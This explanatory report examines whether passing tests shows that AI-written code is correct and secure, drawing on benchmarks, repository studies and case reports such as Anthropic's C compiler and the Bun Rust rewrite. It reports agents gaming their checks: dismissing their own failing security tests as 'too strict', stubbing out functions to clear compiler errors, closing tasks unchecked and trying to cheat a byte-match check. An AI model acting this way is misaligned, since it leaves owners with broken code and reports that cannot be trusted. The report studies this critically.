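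Agents avoided some security flaws much more often than others. On LSCBench, 34% of the six models' attempts produced working and secure code on tasks about memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, compared with 0.7% on tasks that risked revealing private data. Wu and colleagues explain that careful programmers routinely check the length of a list, but nobody can tell from the code alone which data a customer may see. Owners who care about such rules have to state them, and preferably test them.

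### Newer models and requests for security

Checkmarx argues that AI-written code is becoming less safe in practice. Between one generation of Claude models and the next, the gap between the share of answers that worked and the share that were also secure grew from 38 to 63 percentage points. The same results also show that secure, working code became more common. In 2025, no combination of model and agent on SusVibes produced it for more than 13% of tasks, and a year later even the worst model reached 24%. The gap widened because the share of working code rose even faster. Among working answers, the insecure share was 79% for the most capable combination of 2025 and about 65% to 75% for the newer models. A working program is therefore slightly less likely to be insecure than before, but so many more programs work that the number of insecure ones that could be shipped has grown.

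*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, an academic study by Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), gives a more favourable picture. In it, 32 models from seven families each wrote 119 short functions 100 times. In every family, the newest main model wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest. The gap between the share of code that worked and the share that was also secure was 13 to 28 points for the newest main models, and had usually narrowed. Older models could already write most of these short functions, so the working share had less room to rise than on SusVibes, where it grew faster than the secure share.

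A newer model can also bring back a flaw. When a task involved searching a text, older models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that looked for the user's exact words. The newest ones treated the user's input as a regular expression, a search pattern that an attacker can design to tie up a computer for a very long time. Both kinds of search work for ordinary users, so functional tests pass either way. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they change models.

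Asking for secure code helps, though the size of the gain differs between studies. In Kabanov's study, a one-line reminder added 1 to 8 points to the share of answers that were both working and secure. Having the model list likely attacks before it wrote any code raised the share to between 43% and 49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. On LSCBench, one added sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25% to 46%, with little change in how much of its code worked, but raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by only one point.

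Agents can also write security tests if they recognize the need. *SecureVibe* (2026), a study of how to train agents to do this, compared agents' records of their work and reports that the insecure agent was less likely to plan, code or test for security needs that the request left unstated. Wu and colleagues found that even when Kimi K3's own tests exposed a security problem, it tended to argue that "the test is too strict" and leave the code unchanged.

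A different model may succeed on a task that the first one failed. The best single model on LSCBench safely completed 25% of the tasks, but 44% were safely completed by at least one of the six models. Even a perfect choice among their answers would have left the other 56% unsafe or unfinished.

### Tests that agents add to real projects

Studies of public repositories record what agents do in ordinary projects rather than on tasks selected for a benchmark. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects. Agents added or changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else.

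Agents also used mocks more often. A mock replaces a real component during a test and returns prepared answers. Among the commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Mocks are useful when, for example, a test of the shop's checkout shouldn't charge a real credit card. A programmer replaces the payment service with a mock that always returns "paid". But suppose the agent sends the price in pounds and the real service takes amounts in pence. The mock still returns "paid" and the test passes, but in real use the shop collects 90 pence for a 90-pound order.

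Many of the added tests also fail to increase coverage of the new code. Milanese and colleagues summarise a study by Dipongkor and others of 4,882 agent-written pull requests. Where a pull request changed both the program and its tests, the agent's tests raised the share of new lines run by any test in only 36% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. Older tests sometimes ran those lines already, but in Python they ran just 27% of the new lines. People may do no better, since in the 95 Java projects that Milanese and colleagues could build, new program code had about the same test coverage in agent-supported pull requests as in the others.

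Repository studies can also confuse the effects of agents with differences between the projects that use them. When Milanese and colleagues pooled all their projects, agent-supported pull requests changed tests about as often as the rest (60.1% and 59.4%). Within the same project, and for changes of equal size, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times higher with an agent. Projects that use agents heavily may have different testing habits. Hora's figures are pooled in the same way, so part of the difference in mocks may come from the projects.

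### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, found no sign that they were undoing more code. An increase would be expected if passing tests and quick approval were letting a lot of broken code through. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them.

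The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise, and fell slightly across the company. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the company doesn't seem to have reached its target by splitting its work into smaller pieces.

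The study didn't measure the company's tests, so it can't show how much they contributed to the result. It is still good evidence against the view that AI-written code that passes a professional team's checks soon fails. He and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, that quality did not drop suddenly.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change, and undoes that change instead of repairing it. The shop's discount bug would probably never cause one. A customer who pays 100 instead of 90 may not complain, and a developer who heard about it would correct a single comparison. A page that has become slow or a flaw that no attacker has found yet probably wouldn't cause a revert either. The researchers estimated that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether the extra fixes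 repaired old faults or new ones.

People also had fewer chances to notice faults. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company measured merged pull requests per engineer, which captured the gain in speed but not this change in review. An owner who tracks only passing tests would miss it too. The study may also have been too short to reveal faults that build up slowly. He and colleagues cite research on open-source projects that found agents' code needed more rewriting and that projects became more complex after adopting the AI editor Cursor.

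### What teams say about checking AI code

Surveys can reach thousands of companies whose code researchers never see. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a Checkmarx survey of 2,350 developers and security managers in 14 countries, which concluded that verification "has not kept pace". Of the developers, 70% said that AI code generation had created more vulnerabilities in their code in 2025. Organisations where AI wrote more than 80% of the code shipped vulnerable code at 3.4 times the rate of those where it wrote 20% or less.

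These answers depend on what the respondents know and what the survey asks. A company that looks harder for vulnerabilities will report more of them, and Checkmarx sells tools for finding them. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey with a much more positive result, in which 75% of respondents practised "vibe coding" (describing a program to an AI and accepting the code with little review) and 90% of those who did were satisfied.

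Satisfaction is a poor guide to security in particular. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Surveys are more reliable about practices respondents can observe, such as whether anyone reads a change before it ships, than about faults they may never have discovered.

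## Case reports of large programs built by AI

Surveys and repository studies average over many projects, so they can't show how well or badly a pass count measured progress in any one of them. Some developers have published detailed accounts of individual large programs that AI agents wrote. In a few cases, other people later checked the program in ways its own tests had not. The table lists four such programs and the figure each owner could watch during the work.

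| Program | Source of the tests | Figure the owner could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's C compiler | existing compiler test suites, with some added checks | 99% passing on most suites |
| Bun, rewritten in Rust | Bun's existing suite | failing test files, down from 972 to none |
| A SQLite-like database engine | the agents | 282 tests, all passing |
| A decompiled video game | no objective check in the first month | about 80% of the game decompiled |

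### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini had 16 AI agents write a C compiler of about 100,000 lines, which took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Most of the tests came from outside the project. Carlini looked for good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and designed new tests when he noticed a particular kind of mistake. The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including one from GCC that is known to be difficult.

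Passing suites like these doesn't guarantee that a compiler works on large programs. Carlini had earlier given the same project to Claude Opus 4.5, whose compiler could also pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The next model, Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler that built the Linux kernel, several databases and the game Doom. Compiling a large program is a much harder test than a typical one in a suite because thousands of things have to work together, but it adds only one to the count of passing tests.

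While a suite had hundreds of failing tests, the agents could work in parallel because each took a different one. Compiling the kernel was a single test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini used GCC to split up the job. In each trial, the new compiler handled a random selection of the kernel's files and GCC handled the rest. If the resulting kernel broke, the harness could recompile some of the suspect files with GCC and try again. If the new compiler had miscompiled one of 1,000 suspect files, halving the list each time would find it in about ten builds.

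Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, not when it compiled just one of them. Random selection is bad at finding these faults, because if the new compiler gets a tenth of the files in each build, it compiles both files in a given pair in only about 1% of builds. Carlini had to search for such pairs separately.

A report of "all tests passing" from one of these agents could also be based on a small part of the suite. Full runs took too long, so the harness offered a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. With a 10% sample, an agent whose change broke a single test had a 90% chance of missing the failure. Each agent ran the same sample every time so that it could recognise new failures, but samples differed between agents, so another agent might still catch a failure that the first one missed.

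One of the compiler's successes, building Linux for ordinary PCs, depended on GCC. Part of the start-up code has to fit within 32 KB, but the new compiler's version took more than 60 KB, so the compiler passes that part to GCC. Carlini discloses this and calls it cheating. A test that checked only whether Linux starts would still pass.

### Random programs as an outside check

After Anthropic published the compiler, a user reported that it miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. Miscompilation is one of the worst faults a compiler can have, because the compiler accepts a valid program and silently produces machine code that does something else. With samples of this size, the true rates could plausibly be from 8% to 22% for Csmith and from 2% to 11% for YARPGen.

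These rates are compatible with a 99% pass rate on the suites because small error rates add up in a random program, as in Dijkstra's programs with many components. If a program contained 150 operations and the compiler got each one right 99.9% of the time, about 14% of such programs would still be wrong (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰).

According to Regehr (2026), whose research group created both generators, YARPGen computes what each program should print as it writes the program. Csmith doesn't, so testers detect wrong results through differential testing, which compares the program's output from two compilers or from two settings of the same compiler.

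If the outputs differ on a valid program, at least one compiler is wrong. But the C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as dividing by zero, and two correct compilers may disagree on a program that uses them. During Regehr's own testing, an AI agent once received a test program with undefined behaviour, tried to "fix" the compiler to suit it, and went badly wrong. Regehr noticed and threw the work away.

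To find out how far the compiler was from being correct, Regehr ran YARPGen against it in a loop. Whenever the compiler got a program wrong, a tool called C-Vise cut the program down to a few lines that still triggered the bug. Regehr then gave those lines to Codex, with GCC and LLVM (another established compiler) for reference, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test.

One of the shortened programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3, which should give 1,119,164,001, ignoring the remainder. The larger number fits into 32 bits only if the compiler treats it as unsigned, meaning never negative. A compiler that treats the same bits as signed reads −937,475,291 instead. Ten of the 11 bugs that Codex fixed involved this kind of confusion about the sign or size of a whole number. Regehr calls them surface-level bugs, the kind a programmer would make without reading the C standard carefully, and doesn't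 recall ever finding one like them in GCC.

After the eleventh fix, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no miscompilations. Neither did a similar run with Csmith. By the rule of three, 200,000 random programs without a failure put a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of

3 / 200,000 = 0.0015%,

or about one program in 67,000. The bound applies separately to each generator and only to programs like the ones it produces.

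The Csmith run is the more convincing of the two because every bug Regehr fixed had turned up in YARPGen programs, so Csmith worked much like a set of hidden tests. The failure rate on Csmith programs still fell from about 14% to at most 0.0015%. If Codex had only patched the compiler to suit individual YARPGen programs, the Csmith run would probably have revealed it.

This improvement would hardly have been noticeable in the compiler's pass count, which would have risen by 11 with one new test per bug.

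### Whether the compiler was built around its tests

Two weeks before Regehr's post, Lattner (2026), the creator of LLVM, gave a less hopeful account of the compiler's design in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner called the project a milestone and compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices looked to Lattner like attempts to pass tests rather than the more general solutions a human would have built. Lattner therefore expected the compiler not to work well beyond its own test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this.

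The random programs show that Lattner was right about the compiler as Anthropic published it, but they don't support the stronger conclusion that its design made it unable to generalise. Regehr had also considered it possible that agents working against one set of tests had produced a compiler so specialised that nobody could extend it to ordinary C. But after 11 fairly small repairs, the compiler gave "a reasonable impression of being correct" on the part of C that the generators cover.

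The generators produce valid programs, so they don't test whether the compiler rejects invalid ones, as it must. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a post by an experienced compiler writer, describes how the published version handled examples from a book on the C standard. It coped with many rare features, including complex numbers and awkward naming rules. But it accepted programs that do arithmetic on whole records, or that declare two different things with the same name in the same place. The post suggests that models learn from code that already compiles, so they see few examples of what a compiler must reject. There is a free collection of tests for these rules that somebody could add to the compiler's suite.

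The same post describes a fault that comparing outputs could not reveal. The compiler contains code for an optimisation that avoids calculating the same expression twice, but Shape of Code inspected the machine code for a few examples and found no sign of it. The programs still give the right answers, only more slowly. According to Carlini, the compiler's optimised code is generally less efficient than GCC's unoptimised code.

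The clean runs also don't show that the repaired compiler is well written. Regehr doesn't program in Rust, the compiler's language, and judged Codex's fixes only by testing them. The fixes are in Regehr's own copy of the compiler, so the clean results don't apply to the version Anthropic published.

### Bun's inherited test suite

The agents that rewrote Bun had a more complete set of tests than the agents that built the compiler. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for building and testing them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the account comes from a company with an interest in the result.

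Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript. The tests run JavaScript and TypeScript programs through Bun and check the results, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests in 4,174 files, which made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests for the rewrite, and that he confirmed by hand that they were running.

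The work took 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 agents running at a time, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Agents first translated all 1,448 Zig files, but none of the translations worked yet. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got the basic commands to run, and began on the tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's automatic test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Fixing the remaining 23 took another day and a half on Linux, and Windows took longer.

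In this case the falling number of failures was good evidence of progress, because the test suite predated the new code and did not change. The number did not fall smoothly, though. In Sumner's record of 135 test runs, platforms that had passed every test failed again several times before all six platforms passed in the final run.

Passing every test still didn't mean that Bun was free of serious bugs. The old Zig version had been held to the same suite, and Sumner started the rewrite because that version kept leaking memory and crashing. Bun's developers had run the suite with a memory checker on every change, written tests specifically for leaks, and fed random inputs to parts of the program around the clock. The last Zig release still fixed a long list of memory bugs, and others remained.

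One of the remaining bugs shows how a test can miss such a fault. Every time a program asked the old Bun to bundle its source files, Bun kept about 3 MB of memory that it should have released. The bundle itself was correct. Sumner bundled the same small project repeatedly in both versions and measured the memory in use:

| Bundles made | Old version (Zig) | New version (Rust) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,914 MB | 526 MB |
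| 1,000 | 3,506 MB | 586 MB |
| 1,500 | 5,097 MB | 608 MB |
| 2,000 | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |

A test that made one bundle and checked its contents would pass on both versions. The improvement came partly from Rust, which can release memory automatically, and partly from better leak detection that the team added. By July the new version had fixed 128 bugs that users could still reproduce in the old one. The pass rate was 100% both before and after the rewrite, so it could not reflect any of these improvements.

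### Stubs, reviewers and later faults in Bun

Before the agents reached the tests, their measure of progress was the number of compiler errors. Told to get everything to compile, they reduced that number by replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which are empty placeholders, instead of fixing them. If the shop's discount function always returned zero, for example, the program would still compile, and only a test of the price would fail.

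The agents also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner then told the agents that reviewed the code to treat any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation as wrong and reject it. A few hours later, the stubs and long justifications had stopped.

At least two other agents reviewed the code that each agent wrote. The reviewers were also Claude, but they worked in separate sessions, saw only the proposed changes and not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a memory error in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code passed a block of memory to a library that would use it a moment later, then released the memory immediately. The library would have used the memory after it was released, then released it a second time.

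Sumner doesn't report how many faults the reviewers missed, but some got past both them and the tests. By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and no longer did, and had fixed them all. Sumner describes four:

| What went wrong | When it showed |
|---|---|
| A step needed for live page updates stopped running | in the release build, but not in the debugging build |
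| Reading a text file crashed the program | for one text encoding, if the file had an odd number of bytes |
| The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272 | in very large projects |
| Package names gained a stray "r" at the end | in one interactive command that prints links |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In Zig, an assertion (a check written into the code) always runs the expression it checks. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, along with everything inside it. The step for updating pages was inside such an assertion, so a test of the debugging build would have passed while the version that users receive was broken.

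The lower limit on file names had a different cause. An agent had written 64 as a temporary value where the original often used 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right number, but nobody replaced it. A test would need hundreds of thousands of file names to expose the limit, so a suite of 60,000 ordinary tests could easily pass.

Nineteen known regressions is a small number for a program of roughly 780,000 lines. Claude Code, which has many users, switched to the new Bun in mid-June, and Sumner writes that hardly anybody noticed. But the new version had been in use for only three weeks, and the general release had not yet come out. The team also began feeding random inputs to all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read program code and data files. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 fixes, which shows that faults remained long after every test had passed.

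Outside commentators have mainly discussed whether other teams could repeat the rewrite. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists conditions that Sumner's post doesn't spell out: a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, a large budget, and a test suite so robust that "when the test suite passes, you know it works". The article also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks the model does best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success. Bun's test suite came close to meeting Gergely's condition, but the 19 regressions and the old version's memory leaks show that it could still pass when something didn't work.

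### Two SQLite-like engines

SQLite is a small database program that runs inside phones, browsers and many other products. In February 2026 a programmer had six AI agents, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build a similar program in Rust. In three days they produced about 19,000 lines of code and 282 tests, all of which passed. The programmer didn't run SQLite's official tests, expecting the new program to fail them.

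A reader soon found two very simple queries that the engine handled incorrectly. In SQL, the language for querying databases, null stands for a missing value. Joining null to "hello" should give null, because part of the text is unknown, but the engine returned "NULLhello". Asking whether null is greater than 5 should also give null, but the engine crashed.

The agents had instructions to compare the engine with the real SQLite, which would have given the right answer to both queries. Such differential testing can only catch errors in queries that someone runs. Given the crash, probably none of the 282 tests compared null with a number.

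In response to readers, the programmer ran a public set of database tests, and the engine passed 64 queries. One file alone contained more than 1,000 queries, so the engine passed at most about 6% of that file. Most of the failures came from parts of SQL that the agents had never implemented, such as queries inside other queries. The pass rate of 100% had not shown how much was missing. The programmer describes the project as an experiment in coordinating agents, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished database.

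Another AI-written engine modelled on SQLite passed its tests but was 20,171 times slower than SQLite on a basic lookup. Database tests usually check the answer, and a slow search can return the same answer as a fast one. With an index (a sorted list of where each record is), a database can find one customer among a million in about 20 comparisons. If it ignores the index, it may have to read every record. Nobody would notice the difference on a test table with ten customers. An owner who cares about speed needs at least one test with a realistic amount of data and a time limit.

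### A game rebuilt from its machine code

The last case had no test suite at first, but its owner watched a similar kind of progress. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a three-month attempt to decompile a popular video game, which means working backwards from the machine code players buy to source code a programmer can read. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009).

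In the first month, three agents reconstructed about 80% of the game's code and a fourth reviewed it. The game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, and the new code was very readable. Heumann took this steady progress as a sign of quality but later discovered that the code was "semantically wrong". Agents had misjudged the data types that functions use, invented some logic and left out other logic that seemed unnecessary. In one place they had replaced a simple read from memory with a search that took orders of magnitude longer.

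The project's record of completed work was unreliable too. Each source file had its own entry on a task list, and agents sometimes closed an entry without checking thoroughly that the file was done.

The reviewing agent caught some bugs but let many of these changes through, mainly because nobody had defined what counted as correct. The team wanted a faithful copy of the game but also a more modern one, so a difference from the original might be deliberate. The reviewer also tended to accept the reasons agents gave in their comments without comparing the code with the original. Heumann likens this to prompt injection, in which text that a model reads changes its behaviour against its owner's wishes. Bun's reviewers could also read such comments, but Sumner had told them to treat a long excuse as grounds for rejection.

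Heumann's team put modernisation aside and added an automatic check. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that such checks compile the reconstructed code with the compiler and settings that the game's developers used, and fail if the result is not byte-for-byte identical to the original.

A pass on such a check is much stronger evidence than a pass on an ordinary test. A test of the shop's discount code covers one order, but two functions with identical machine code behave identically on every order, provided that the functions and data they use are also the same. Dijkstra's objection that nobody can try every input doesn't apply, because the comparison uses no inputs. The check can still reject correct code, since a compiler may produce different instructions for two equivalent versions of a function.

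The agents at first tried to cheat the new check, according to Tom's Hardware. By October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original. The 80% from the first month isn't comparable to this 83%, because it measured how much of the game the agents had worked on. Comparing the two would make it look as if the agents had made almost no progress in two months.

Few owners can use a check this strict, because it requires the original compiler and an existing program whose behavior the new one should match exactly, including its bugs. The method works for recovering old software, but it can't help with an entirely new program.

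### The limits of case reports

People tend to publish projects that succeeded or that failed in an interesting way. Sumner planned to spend a week on the Bun rewrite and didn't expect it to work. If it had failed, there might have been no post. Nobody knows how many similar attempts were abandoned. Faults also come to light mostly when someone looks for them. A leading expert in random testing took an interest in Anthropic's compiler, but most agent-built programs get no such attention.

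Five cases are also very few. If they were a random sample of agent-built programs, and an outside check found serious faults in all five despite a full set of passing tests, the true share of programs with such faults could still be as low as 55%. At that share, five out of five would occur about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). These programs were not a random sample, so even that weak bound doesn't hold.

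Bun may have done well because it inherited its tests, and the engine with 282 tests may have done badly because agents wrote its tests. That would fit the experiments on tests written by the AI that wrote the code, but these two cases can't confirm it, because the projects differed in other ways. Bun's agents had a newer model, a far larger budget, an existing program to translate and close supervision from its creator. The engine's agents had three days and a few personal subscriptions. Nobody has had agents rewrite Bun without its test suite to see how much worse the result would be.

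Comparing a project with its own earlier state removes some of these differences. Regehr changed little apart from fixing the 11 bugs, so it is safe to credit the clean runs to those fixes. The game project is harder to interpret because its team added the strict check, dropped the goal of modernising the code and, judging by TechSpot's figure of 17 agents, used many more agents. The experiment with the rebuilt data table still comes closest to having a proper comparison group, but its program is much smaller than any of these.
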